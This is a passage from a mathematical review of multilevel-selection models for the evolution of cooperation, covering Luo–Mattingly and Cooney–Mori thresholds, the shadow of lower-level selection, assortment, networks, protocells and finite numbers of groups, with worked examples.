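Describing the example of two groups of ten takes two numbers, the cooperators' share of each group, and describing a thousand groups this way takes a thousand numbers, all changing at once. With that many groups, a model can instead track only the fraction of groups that are 10% cooperators, the fraction that are 20% cooperators, and so on. Kimura tracked such a distribution in 1983 for groups of finite size. From 2010, modelers returned to the idea with explicit births and deaths of groups, and then let the groups become infinitely large.

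Simon (2010), in *A dynamical model of two-level selection*, let individuals be born and die at rates that depend on the state of the whole environment, while groups split and go extinct at their own rates. One version of the model moves from one random event to the next and can be simulated exactly. Another, for very large populations, is a partial differential equation that can be solved numerically. The populations often settled into complicated mixtures of groups that differed in size, age and level of cooperation. Later models of this type also allowed groups to merge. These models are realistic, but they give no formula for when cooperation survives, so the user has to compute the outcome case by case.

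### Copying whole groups

Shishi Luo gave up some of that realism in 2014, in *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection*, and the simpler model did lead to a formula. There are m groups, each with exactly n members. As Luo and Mattingly (2015), in *Scaling Limits of a Model for Selection at Two Scales*, describe the model, two processes run side by side:

- Within groups, each cooperator reproduces at rate 1 and each defector at the higher rate 1 + s. The offspring replaces a random member of the same group.
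- Among groups, a group with a share x of cooperators produces a complete copy of itself at rate w(1 + ax). The copy replaces a random group.

Luo and Mattingly had viruses in mind, with patients as the groups and slow-replicating strains as the cooperators. A fast-replicating strain outcompetes slower ones inside a patient, but if it makes the patient too ill to go out, it spreads to fewer people.

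A copy of a group with 60% cooperators also has 60% cooperators, so reproduction by copying cannot create a more cooperative group than those that already exist, whereas the random splitting in the 2006 model can.

The strength of group competition is

λ = wa/s

λ combines how often groups reproduce, how much cooperation helps them reproduce, and how much defection helps an individual. If defectors reproduce 1% faster than cooperators (s = 0.01), all-cooperator groups reproduce 20% faster than all-defector groups (a = 0.2), and groups reproduce a tenth as often as individuals (w = 0.1), then λ is 2. If groups reproduced only a hundredth as often as individuals, λ would be 0.2.

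### The continuum equation

In *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Cooney (2018) replaced the fixed advantages in Luo's model with payoffs from a game. Individuals reproduce according to their own payoffs, and groups according to the average payoff of their members. Cooney then derived the equation for the distribution of groups in two steps.

The first step is to let the number of groups grow without limit. Each birth or death changes the fraction of groups with a given composition by only 1/m, so the random fluctuations average out. The second step is to let group size grow without limit. Drift within groups enters the equation with a factor of 1/n, so it disappears too. What remains is

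∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) π(x) f] + λ f [G(x) − Ḡ]

The terms are:

- f is the density of groups with cooperator share x at time t. Where f is high, there are many groups with about that share.
- π(x) is a defector's payoff advantage over a cooperator in such a group. In the donation game it is always c.
- G(x) is the group's success, meaning its average payoff. In the donation game it is (b − c)x.
- Ḡ is the average success of all groups.

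In this version, λ is the rate at which groups reproduce relative to individuals, multiplied by the ratio of the two intensities of selection. If the two intensities are equal, λ = 1 means that groups reproduce as often as their members, and λ = 0.25 means that they reproduce once every four individual lifetimes. Cooney measures time in units that lengthen as selection weakens, so one unit is about 100 individual lifetimes if the intensity of individual selection is 0.01.

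The first term on the right describes selection within groups, which moves every group towards defection at speed x(1 − x)π(x), as in the equation for a single large group, without changing the number of groups. The second term describes competition among groups, which multiplies groups that do better than average and removes those that do worse, without changing the composition of any group.

Suppose that b = 5, c = 0.5, λ = 1 and half of the whole population cooperates. In a group with 90% cooperators, their share falls at a rate of 4.5 percentage points per unit of time. The number of such groups grows at a rate of 1 × 4.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.8, which would multiply it by six in one unit of time if nothing else changed. In a group with 10% cooperators, their share falls at the same rate as in the first group, but the number of such groups shrinks at a rate of 1.8.

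If the two terms balance, the distribution stops changing even though defectors are still spreading within every group. Copies of more cooperative groups continually replace groups that have become less cooperative.

### Why nearly pure groups decide the long run

This balance needs a lasting supply of groups near full cooperation. Neither drift nor copying can create that supply, so it has to come from groups that started with very few defectors.

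Cooperation in such groups declines slowly at first. While defectors are rare, their share grows in proportion to e^(ct). With c = 0.5, a group that starts with 10% defectors reaches 50% after 4.4 units of time. A group that starts with 1% takes 9.2 units, and one that starts with one defector per million takes 27.6. Each tenfold reduction in the initial share of defectors delays the decline by about 4.6 units.

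The outcome therefore depends on how scarce these groups are at the start, which the tail exponent θ measures. The simplest starting distributions with a given θ have the density

θ(1 − x)^(θ−1)

The fraction of groups in which defectors make up less than a share y is then y^θ.

| Tail exponent θ | Average share of cooperators | Groups with under 10% defectors | Groups with under 1% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
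| 0.5 | 67% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

With θ = 1, every composition is equally common. Other starting distributions have the same θ if the fraction of groups with a defector share below y shrinks in proportion to y^θ as y approaches zero. The rest of the distribution does not affect θ.

The threshold now follows from comparing two rates. To be mostly cooperative at a late time t, a group must have started with a defector share below roughly e^(−ct). The fraction of groups that did so is about e^(−θct), which shrinks at the rate θc. But those groups have reproduced nearly as well as all-cooperator groups the whole time, so compared with all-defector groups they have multiplied at the rate λ(b − c). Cooperation survives if the gain exceeds the loss:

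λ(b − c) > θc

Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved the general version. Cooperation survives if λ exceeds

λ* = θ × π(1) / (G(1) − G(0))

Here π(1) is a defector's advantage in an all-cooperator group, and G(1) − G(0) is the success of all-cooperator groups minus that of all-defector groups. Luo and Mattingly had already proved the special case in which both quantities equal 1 and the threshold is λ > θ. Cooney had found the same pattern for particular families of games. The 2022 proof covers any smoothly varying payoffs for which defectors always do better than cooperators within a group and all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups.

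The formula does not include payoffs in evenly mixed groups because a group spends only a limited time near an even mix. A group that starts near full cooperation lingers there, passes through the even mix fairly quickly and then stays near full defection.

Above the threshold, cooperators and defectors persist together. In Luo and Mattingly's version, the distribution of groups by their fraction of cooperators, x, settles to a density proportional to x^(λ−θ−1)(1 − x)^(θ−1). With θ = 1 and λ = 3, 19% of groups have more than 90% cooperators and 1% have fewer than 10%. With λ = 1.5, those figures are 5% and 32%.

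### A high average is not enough

Because θ depends only on the groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, a population's average level of cooperation can be a very poor guide to whether cooperation survives. Suppose every group starts with exactly 95% cooperators. No group has fewer than 5% defectors, so the supply of highly cooperative groups runs out and defectors take over, however strong group competition is. Suppose instead that 99% of groups are pure defectors and the other 1% are spread evenly over all compositions. Only 0.5% of individuals cooperate, but θ is 1. With b = 5 and c = 0.5, cooperation survives if λ exceeds 1/9.

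Cooperation can also become widespread before it disappears. Luo and Mattingly show that a tiny number of highly cooperative groups can move the population arbitrarily far from full defection, even though it eventually returns there. For example, if 1% of groups start with 99.9% cooperators and the rest contain only defectors, with λ = 1 and the same payoffs, copies of the cooperative groups replace practically all the others within five units of time. Cooperators then make up about 99% of the population. Their share falls to 50% by about fourteen units and continues towards zero. The overall share of cooperators also rose and then fell in the two groups of ten when they stayed apart.

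Such an excursion makes it hard to infer the long-run result from a simulation or an experiment. A rise in cooperation shows that competition among groups currently outweighs selection within them, but it doesn't show that λ is above λ*.

### The rule for the donation game

In the donation game, π(1) is c and G(1) − G(0) is b − c. Cooperation therefore survives if

b/c > 1 + θ/λ

Three cases show how the two quantities work:

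| Starting groups and competition | θ | λ | Required b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compositions equally common, groups reproduce as often as individuals | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/1 = 2 |
| Nearly pure groups scarce, groups reproduce as often as individuals | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3/1 = 4 |
| Nearly pure groups scarce, groups reproduce once in four lifetimes | 3 | 0.25 | 1 + 3/0.25 = 13 |

The descriptions assume that selection is equally intense at both levels. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.5, cooperation survives only in the first case. At a ratio of 10, as with b = 5 and c = 0.5, it survives in the first two. In the third case, cooperation would need λ above 1/3, or more than about one group reproduction in every three individual lifetimes.

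The general formula also gives the threshold for other games. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a defector among cooperators gains T − R = 2, and an all-cooperator group earns R − P = 2 more per member than an all-defector group, so λ* equals θ. The gain from defecting against another defector, P − S, doesn't affect this threshold. It did matter in the 2006 model, where a lone cooperator has to take over a group of defectors. In the continuum equation, highly cooperative groups exist from the start, so the outcome depends only on whether they multiply faster than defectors spread within them.

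Extra rewards for mutual cooperation help cooperators both within groups and in competition between groups. In the game used earlier to test Hamilton's rule, two cooperators each receive an extra 0.8. This reduces a defector's advantage among cooperators from 1 to 0.2 and raises the advantage of an all-cooperator group from 1 to 1.8, so the threshold λ* falls from θ to θ/9.

### What became of group size and group number

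The rule b/c > 1 + θ/λ contains neither n nor m, because both are infinite. Kimura's condition, which applies to infinitely many finite groups, contains only n, and the 2006 rule contains both.

The two rules have the same form, but θ/λ and n/m measure different things. θ describes the groups at the start and λ the relative pace and strength of competition, and neither can be calculated from the size and number of groups. The rules also respond differently to how often groups reproduce. In the 2006 model with rare splitting, a group made up only of cooperators stays that way until it splits, so making splits ten times rarer leaves the threshold unchanged. In the continuum equation, mixed groups never become uniform, so defectors keep gaining within them for as long as group reproduction is delayed. If groups reproduce a tenth as often, λ falls to a tenth of its value and θ/λ rises tenfold.

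A formula that assumes infinitely large groups also omits drift, the random fluctuations within groups. *Individual-based models under various time-scales* (2019) reports that reducing these fluctuations strongly hinders the response to selection among groups, so the formula leaves out one of the main advantages of small groups. Luo and Mattingly also derived a different limit, in which selection weakens at both levels as groups become larger and more numerous. The equations for this limit retain both randomness and the ratio n/m.

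### Assortment within groups

In the models so far, every member of a group is equally likely to meet every other. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, kept the same groups but dropped this assumption. With probability r, an individual meets someone of its own type, and otherwise a random member of its group. Here r describes how members of a group interact, not how closely related they are.

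In a group with cooperator share x, a cooperator now earns b[r + (1 − r)x] − c and a defector earns b(1 − r)x. The defector's advantage is therefore c − rb, which is smaller than before. An all-cooperator group still earns b − c per member, because everyone in it meets a cooperator anyway. Cooperation survives if λ(b − c) > θ(c − rb), and solving for b/c gives

b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + θr)

Without assortment (r = 0), this is the previous rule. Without competition among groups (λ = 0), it becomes b/c > 1/r, which is Hamilton's rule. For the hardest of the three cases above, with θ = 3 and λ = 0.25, the thresholds are:

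| Assortment r | Required b/c with assortment alone | Required b/c with group competition as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no benefit is enough | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |

Weak assortment and weak group competition can therefore sustain cooperation together even when neither could alone. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 7, cooperators survive with both 10% assortment and group competition, but die out with the same assortment in a single group or with group competition and no assortment.

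Reputation affects the threshold in the same way as assortment, but it requires members to know something about one another. If cooperators recognize a defector with probability r and refuse to help it, the defector's advantage among cooperators is again c − rb.

### Why sparse networks can make cooperation harder

In a single group, restricting each member to a few neighbors is often another way to bring cooperators together. Suppose each member has k neighbors, and when someone dies, the neighbors compete to fill the empty place. Earlier work had shown that cooperation can then spread if b/c exceeds k, so the sparsest networks favor cooperation most.

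Competition among groups can reverse this. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* compares three ways in which a type can spread through a network:

- Death–birth: a random member dies, and its neighbors compete for the place.
- Imitation: a random member keeps its own type or copies a neighbor's, depending on their payoffs.
- Birth–death: a member reproduces according to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbor.

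For networks with three neighbors per member, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

| How types spread | Required b/c, single group | Required b/c, strong group competition (θ = 1, λ = 5) | Required b/c, weak group competition (θ = 3, λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | no benefit is enough | 1.20 | 13 |
| Death–birth | 3 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Imitation | 5 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Birth–death | no benefit is enough | 1.60 | 37 |

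Under death–birth updating, a network raises the threshold when the number of neighbors, k, is below 2λ/θ, which is ten when θ = 1 and λ = 5. With three neighbors, a defector's advantage in a nearly cooperative group is 2.25c − 0.75b, compared with c without a network. The network magnifies the cost of cooperating but also subtracts part of the benefit from the defector's advantage. When b is less than about 1.7 times c, the subtracted benefit is too small to make up for the magnified cost. The network can therefore harm cooperation only when group competition is strong enough for cooperation to survive at such low ratios of b to c.

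Death–birth updating never raises the required ratio by more than 0.07, and under weak group competition the same network lowers it from 13 to 2.8. Birth–death updating does much more harm. It multiplies the θ/λ in the rule by k/(k − 2), a factor of three when each member has three neighbors, and raises the threshold at every strength of group competition. The effect of a sparse network therefore depends more on how behavior spreads along it than on how many neighbors each member has.

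### Starting conditions and mutation

This threshold depends permanently on where the population starts, unlike most thresholds in population genetics. Defectors multiply at the same rate in all nearly pure groups, so the relative numbers of groups with 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% defectors keep the same pattern, and θ never changes. Two populations with identical payoffs and equally strong competition can therefore have different long-run outcomes because one started with fewer nearly pure groups.

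Some starting distributions have no single θ, because nearly pure groups become scarce irregularly. Cooney and Mori define a lower and an upper exponent for these cases. Defectors take over if λ is below the threshold calculated from the lower exponent, and cooperation persists if λ is above it. But unless the two exponents are equal, the population never settles into a steady distribution that includes cooperators.

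θ is hard to determine for real groups. A group of a thousand has either no defectors or at least 0.1%. With c = 0.5, a group that starts with a single defector reaches 50% defectors after about fourteen units of time. Beyond that point, the formula relies on groups that started with fewer than 0.1% defectors but not zero, which is impossible in a group of a thousand. If even a small fraction of groups has no defectors at the start, θ is zero and the equation predicts that cooperators will take over the whole population, however weak competition among groups is. Such groups need not be rare, since about one in 200 groups of 50 formed at random from a pool with 90% cooperators contains no defectors.

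That prediction depends on the absence of mutation. Suppose that one cooperator in a million turns into a defector per unit of time. With c = 0.5, a group that starts with only cooperators reaches 50% defectors after about 26 units. Every other group reaches that point sooner, and copying groups can't restore the lost cooperators. In an equation without drift, even very rare mutation of this kind eventually eliminates cooperation at any value of λ, except for the few cooperators that reverse mutation might supply. The journal version of Luo and Mattingly's paper, *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (2017), mentions more general models with mutation and migration, but notes that their long-run behavior is harder to determine.

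In finite groups, drift or a small number of founders can restore pure groups. The condition for cooperation then depends on group size, as it does for Kimura and for Takeuchi and colleagues. The rule b/c > 1 + θ/λ is more useful when groups are large and copy one another faithfully, and when the period is too short for new defectors to arise in the purest groups.

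## 2018 to 2025: why strong group competition can still miss the best outcome

Cooperation survives when λ is above the threshold λ*, but groups may still do much worse than they could. In the long run, average group success above the threshold is

G(1) − (θ/λ) × π(1)

Here G(1) is the success of an all-cooperator group, π(1) is a defector's advantage in such a group, and θ measures how scarce groups made up almost entirely of cooperators were at the start. Below the threshold, average success falls to G(0), the success of an all-defector group.

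In the donation game with b = 5, c = 0.5 and θ = 1, the formula gives 4.5 − 0.5/λ. Average success is 4 at λ = 1 and 4.45 at λ = 10, and each doubling of λ halves the remaining gap to 4.5. For any game, the long-run average can also be written as

(λ*/λ) G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ) G(1)

At twice the threshold, the population's success is therefore halfway between that of all-defector groups and that of all-cooperator groups. At ten times the threshold, it is nine tenths of the way to the all-cooperator level. Cooney and Mori give the weights in this form. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* prints the first weight upside down, which would make the two weights add up to more than 1.

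As competition between groups gets stronger, average success approaches G(1), the success of an all-cooperator group, but never exceeds it. In the donation game no group can do better than that, but in some other games a group does better with a few defectors.

### When a mixed group does best

Suppose that two cooperators who meet each receive an extra amount d on top of b − c. The game used earlier to test Hamilton's rule had d = 0.8. The extra amount can also be negative, for example if two cooperators partly duplicate each other's work. With b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1, the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

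| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c + d = 0.5 | −c = −1 |
| Defector | b = 2.5 | 0 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperator and a defector together earn 1.5, while two cooperators together earn only 1. A group with cooperator share x has an average payoff of

G(x) = (b − c)x + dx² = 1.5x − x²

A group's success peaks at 0.5625 when 75% of its members cooperate, the share given by x = −(b − c)/(2d). (*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* omits the minus sign, which would make the best share negative.) Success is 0.5 both when all members cooperate and when half do.

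A defector's advantage in a group is c − dx, or 1 + x, so it is 2 among cooperators. With θ = 1, the threshold is λ* = 2/0.5 = 4. The long-run formula gives the average success at each λ, and Cooney and Mori's formula for the steady distribution of groups gives the cooperators' share:

| Strength of group competition λ | Average group success | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0 | 0% |
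| 8 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 400 | 0.495 | 49% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 50% |

The population never reaches the best composition, however strong competition between groups becomes. It settles at 50% cooperators, where groups earn exactly what an all-cooperator group earns. The best groups become very rare. At λ = 400, fewer than one group in 100,000 has at least 75% cooperators.

Researchers call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection. Cooney found it in 2018 for games whose equation for selection within groups can be solved exactly. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) extended the result to every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooney and Mori then proved it for the same broad class of payoffs that their formula for λ* covers.

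In two-player games, the average payoff is symmetric around its peak. If the best group is 25 percentage points short of full cooperation, the population settles another 25 points lower. How much this costs depends on where the best share lies:

| Best share of cooperators | Share under unlimited competition | Part of the best possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 99% |
| 75% | 50% | 89% |
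| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 55% | 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | none |

The last column measures gains relative to an all-defector group. The shadow hardly matters when the best group is nearly all cooperators, but it removes most of the benefit of group competition when the best group is close to an even mix.

At moderate strengths of group competition, the payoff may fall short mainly because competition is too weak, rather than because of the ceiling. At λ = 8, the example population's payoff is 0.25, which is 0.3125 less than the best group's. Stronger competition could make up 0.25 of that shortfall, and the ceiling accounts for the remaining 0.0625. If selection is equally intense at both levels, λ = 8 already means that groups reproduce eight times as often as their members.

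### Why the best groups do not take over

Groups with 75% cooperators reproduce faster than any others, but they don't stay at 75%. Defectors keep spreading, and the share of cooperators in such a group falls to 50% within about 0.7 units of time. The group's copies decline just as quickly, so only groups with more than 75% cooperators can replace them. Those groups in turn come from still more cooperative ones, and ultimately from groups near full cooperation.

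If a group has 75% cooperators after a very long time, its ancestor groups must have been close to full cooperation for most of that time, because the share of cooperators declines slowly only while defectors are rare. Those ancestors reproduced at about the rate of an all-cooperator group, 0.5λ, which is slower than the 0.5625λ of the best groups.

The line does benefit from passing through the best compositions. As it falls from near full cooperation to 50%, it leaves about twice as many copies at λ = 8 as it would have by staying fully cooperative, and about 30 times as many at λ = 40. But it gets this bonus only once, however long the line has existed, so the bonus raises the number of groups without changing their long-run growth rate.

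That rate also has to allow for the loss of nearly pure groups. As in the derivation of λ*, the fraction of groups that started close enough to full cooperation to remain cooperative shrinks at the rate θπ(1). If no groups were removed to make room for new ones, the number of groups would therefore grow in the long run at the rate

λG(1) − θπ(1)

or at λG(0) if that is larger. Cooney and Mori prove this. The number of groups also grows at λ times their average success, so dividing the growth rate by λ gives the formula at the start of this section.

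The same reasoning explains why groups accumulate at 50% cooperators when competition between groups is very strong. Average success is then close to 0.5. Groups with between 50% and 100% cooperators do better than average and multiply as their share of cooperators declines. Once that share falls below 50%, they do worse than average and other groups soon replace them.

Defectors eventually take over at any value of λ even if every group starts with the best mix, 75% cooperators, just as they did when every group started with 95%. If a few groups start and stay completely free of defectors, those groups take over instead, and average success is then exactly 0.5. For starting distributions without a single θ, average success may keep fluctuating, but Cooney and Mori prove that its long-run time average still cannot exceed G(1).

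Assortment within groups lowers the threshold but does not raise the ceiling on average success. In the example, 40% assortment reduces a defector's advantage among cooperators from 2 to 1, which lowers the threshold from 4 to 2 and raises average success at λ = 8 from 0.25 to 0.375. The ceiling remains 0.5, the success of an all-cooperator group. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* notes the same limitation for reciprocity.

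### How much should cooperators give?

So far, cooperators have given up either a fixed amount of payoff or none. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* also considers a game in which they can vary their effort. An individual's payoff is its partner's effort multiplied by the difference between a constant and its own effort. If the constant is 10 and everyone makes effort h, each gets h(10 − h). A group whose members all make the same effort therefore does best when that effort is 5, which gives each member 25.

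Now suppose that cooperators make effort h and defectors make none. A defector among cooperators earns 10h, which is h² more than a cooperator earns. Average success in the long run is then

h(10 − h) − (θ/λ)h²

provided that λ is above the threshold θh/(10 − h). More generous cooperators make their groups more successful, but they also make defection more profitable. Raising h from 4 to 5 increases the success of an all-cooperator group only from 24 to 25, while a defector's advantage rises from 16 to 25.

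The effort that gives the highest long-run success is 5λ/(λ + θ), which is always less than 5. With θ = 1:

| λ | Best effort in the long run | Average success at that effort | Average success at effort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Economists call a solution like this "second best", meaning the best available when a constraint rules out the ideal. Here the constraint is that defectors will exploit whatever cooperators give. The second-best effort matters most when group competition is weak. At λ = 1, cooperators who make the socially ideal effort disappear, but those who make half that effort survive and achieve half of the ideal success.

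This calculation compares populations whose cooperators make different fixed efforts, so it doesn't show that a population would reach the second-best effort by itself. Another of Cooney and Mori's results suggests one way it could. They considered populations with several kinds of groups, each playing its own game, and gave a condition under which the kind with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. If cooperators make effort 2.5 in some groups and effort 5 in others, and θ is 1 for both kinds, the groups with the lower effort win at λ = 1, even though an all-cooperator group earns less at effort 2.5 (18.75) than at effort 5 (25). This requires that groups never exchange members and that copied groups keep the effort level of the original.

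A minimum effort for defectors also helps, because it reduces what they gain by defecting. If defectors make an effort of 1 instead of 0, the best effort for cooperators at λ = 1 rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and average success rises from 12.5 to about 15.1.

### Genes that need each other

The shadow is most severe when a group needs equal amounts of two competing types. Cooney, Rossine and colleagues (2021), in *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes*, studied this case in protocells, which may have preceded living cells. Each protocell contains two kinds of genes. Fast genes copy themselves more quickly and act as defectors, while slow genes act as cooperators. Protocells also reproduce as wholes, at a rate that depends on the share x of slow genes:

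G(x) = x(1 − ηx)

The number η measures how much the protocell needs both genes. At η = 0, only slow genes help it reproduce, so more of them is always better. When η is above one half, a mixture is best. At η = 1, a protocell reproduces fastest with equal shares of the two genes, and not at all if either is missing.

If fast genes have an advantage s within protocells, the threshold for the slow gene to survive is

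λ* = θs / (1 − η)

With θ = 1 and s = 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 at η = 0.5, 0.1 at η = 0.9 and 1 at η = 0.99. At η = 1 there is no threshold, and the fast gene takes over however small its advantage and however strong the competition among protocells. This happens because a protocell with only slow genes then reproduces no better than one with only fast genes. In the earlier games, groups made up almost entirely of cooperators sustained cooperation. Here, protocells with almost only slow genes have no such advantage to offset their losses to the fast gene. The population ends up with protocells that reproduce poorly because they have lost the slow gene, which they need.

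Cooney and colleagues then added a third type, a slow gene and a fast gene linked so that they replicate as one unit. A protocell with only linked pairs always has equal shares of the two genes, so the pure group is now also the best group, and the limit G(1) no longer prevents the best outcome. If protocell reproduction depends on the mix of genes as before, G(1) is 0.25 for linked pairs at η = 1, and the threshold is 4θ times the fast gene's advantage over the pair. Linking removes the conflict between the two genes in a pair, but unlinked fast genes can still outcompete the pair, so group competition remains necessary.

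Cooney and colleagues showed mathematically that both genes can persist when only fast genes and linked pairs compete. When slow genes also compete, their evidence comes from numerical solutions. They propose this persistence as a reason why early genes joined into chromosomes.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had earlier given a different reason for linking genes, which applies to small groups. A protocell with few gene copies can lose a necessary gene by chance when it divides, and linking the genes makes this less likely. In the model of Cooney and colleagues, each protocell has so many copies that chance has no effect, and linking protects the slow gene from faster competitors. In the earlier models without linking, an intermediate number of copies worked best, because protocells with few copies lost genes by chance and those with many lost them to faster competitors.

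The strict result at η = 1 also depends on leaving out drift. Cooney and colleagues cite work by José Fontanari and Maurizio Serva, who adapted Kimura's equation to two equally necessary genes. Their model includes drift and migration, and the two genes can coexist in it for some parameter values. The shadow in its strictest form therefore applies to very large groups and may not limit small groups in the same way.

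### Groups that compete in pairs

In all these models, a group reproduces at a rate that depends only on its own composition. In wars and commercial rivalries, a group's success often depends on its opponent. Alexiou and Cooney (2025; preprint 2024) examined whether the shadow remains when groups compete in pairs, in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*.

Two random groups meet, and one with cooperator share x beats one with share y with probability ρ(x, y). A copy of the winner then replaces the loser. For some choices of ρ, this gives the same equation as before. For example, Robert Boyd and colleagues simulated human cultural evolution using ρ(x, y) = 1/2 + (x − y)/2. Because x and y appear in separate terms, Cooney and Mori's proofs still apply.

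Alexiou and Cooney focused on rules for which those proofs fail. In their main example, the group with the higher average payoff is more likely to win, but each further increase in its lead adds less to its chances. With the payoffs from the 75% example and their standard setting for sensitivity to payoffs, an all-cooperator group beats an all-defector group 73% of the time. Against an all-cooperator group, a group with 75% cooperators wins only 53% of the time, and a group with 50% cooperators wins half the time.

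They proved that the new equation has exactly one solution for each starting distribution and that the scarcity of nearly pure groups, as measured by the lower and upper exponents, does not change over time. They also proved that defectors take over when λ is small enough. In the 75% example with θ = 1, the proof covers values of λ below about 3.9. The actual threshold is probably

λ* = θπ(1) / (ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1))

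which is about 4.3 in this case, but that formula is a conjecture. The proof and the conjecture give the same value when no pair of groups is more unequal than an all-cooperator group and an all-defector group. They differ here because the 75% group is stronger than the all-cooperator group. In this model λ measures only how often groups compete, so its values are not directly comparable with those in the earlier tables.

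For the long-run outcome, Alexiou and Cooney proved a conditional result. If the population has a steady distribution with tail exponent θ that includes cooperators, a random group from it beats an all-cooperator group with probability

1/2 − θπ(1)/(2λ)

In the 75% example with θ = 1, this figure is 47.5% at λ = 40. It approaches 50% as λ increases but never exceeds it, and this limit is another form of the shadow. The limit applies to victories over all-cooperator groups, which may not exactly track average payoff when ρ is a curved function of the payoff difference. Alexiou and Cooney have not proved that such a steady distribution exists or that the population converges to it.

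Their simulations suggest that it does both. When all group compositions started out equally common, cooperation in the 75% example first survived at about the conjectured threshold. As λ increased, the cooperators' share approached 50%, just as it does when groups reproduce independently. They found the same pattern in a game where cooperators and defectors coexist at 50% each within a single group. The best share of cooperators in that game was 87.5%, but under strong group competition the population settled near 75%. The shadow therefore probably remains when groups compete in pairs, though only the conditional result has been proved.

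The outcome is different when all-cooperator groups are the most successful and cooperators do better than defectors once they are common enough within a group. Above that tipping point, groups become more cooperative even without group competition. Cooney proved in 2019 that any amount of group competition then leads to full cooperation, provided that some groups start above the tipping point. Alexiou and Cooney proved the same for groups that compete in pairs. They suggest that punishing defectors and norms based on reputation can create such a tipping point.

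## 2018 to 2026: few groups, chance and competition between neighbours

The threshold λ* and the shadow of lower-level selection describe populations with so many groups that chance among them averages out. When only a few groups compete, luck can easily outweigh success. The Moran formula for a newcomer with constant relative fitness gives the exact odds if one treats whole groups as individuals and every new copy of a group replaces a random group. If one of m groups is f times as successful as each of the others, it takes over with probability

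(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/f^m)

| Number of groups m | Chance if equally successful | Chance if 10% more successful | Chance if 50% more successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| 50 | 2% | 9.2% | 33% |

In the 2006 model with b = 5, c = 0.5 and w = 0.1, all-cooperator groups have a 50% advantage over all-defector groups.

A single group is less likely to take over when there are more groups, because it has more rivals to displace, but success then matters more relative to luck. A group whose rivals are each 10% more successful has a 16% chance of taking over among five groups, but less than a 0.1% chance among fifty. In general, a single better group among worse ones is f^(m−1) times as likely to take over as a single worse group among better ones, where m is the number of groups and f is the better group's success divided by the worse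 group's. With a 10% advantage, that factor is about 1.5 for five groups and 107 for fifty.

As a rule of thumb, selection among groups outweighs chance only if the number of groups times the advantage is well above one. With a 10% advantage, this product is 0.5 for five groups and 5 for fifty. Five groups would need a 100% advantage to reach 5, and even a group twice as successful as each of its four rivals takes over only 52% of the time. Cooperation is more likely to take over if it is already common. When half the groups are cooperative and have a 10% advantage, cooperation takes over 55% of the time with four groups and 92% with fifty.

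Slow turnover doesn't change these odds, but it makes takeovers slower. A group's lifetime here means the average time before a copy of another group replaces it. Among m groups, a group that takes over by luck alone needs m − 1 lifetimes on average, which is four with five groups and 49 with fifty. A 10% advantage hardly shortens the takeover with five groups, but with fifty it reduces the average to about 39 lifetimes. In the 2006 model with groups of ten and q = 0.001, a full group goes through about 100 generations of its members before it splits. With a 10% advantage, a takeover therefore lasts about 400 generations with five groups and 4,000 with fifty, and ten times as long if groups split a tenth as often. Most attempts also fail, so even with that advantage, about four better groups have to arise, one after another, before one takes over among five groups, and about eleven among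 fifty.

### The threshold for a finite number of groups

These odds assume a group that is already uniform, but a new cooperator first has to take over its own group. The appendix to *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* combines the two steps for any payoffs and compares a cooperator's chance of taking over with a defector's. It again assumes that groups become uniform before they compete and that each member counts as one of its own partners.

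With exponential fitness, the ratio of the two chances is a product with one factor for each stage. Within the group there are n − 1 stages. A defector's advantage changes steadily from π(0), when cooperators are rare, to π(1), when they are common, so on average it is halfway between the two. Among groups there are m − 1 stages, because the number of cooperative groups can be anything from 1 to m − 1 while the outcome is open. An all-cooperator group has the same advantage, G(1) − G(0), at each of them. If selection is W times as intense among groups as within them, the cooperator has the better chance when W exceeds

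W* = (n − 1)/(m − 1) × ½[π(0) + π(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)]

The m − 1 corrects the m − 2 printed in the appendix. That error doubles the threshold for three groups and makes it infinite for two. In the 2006 rule, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), the m − 2 is correct because a cooperator cannot give help to itself, and this cancels one stage of competition among groups.

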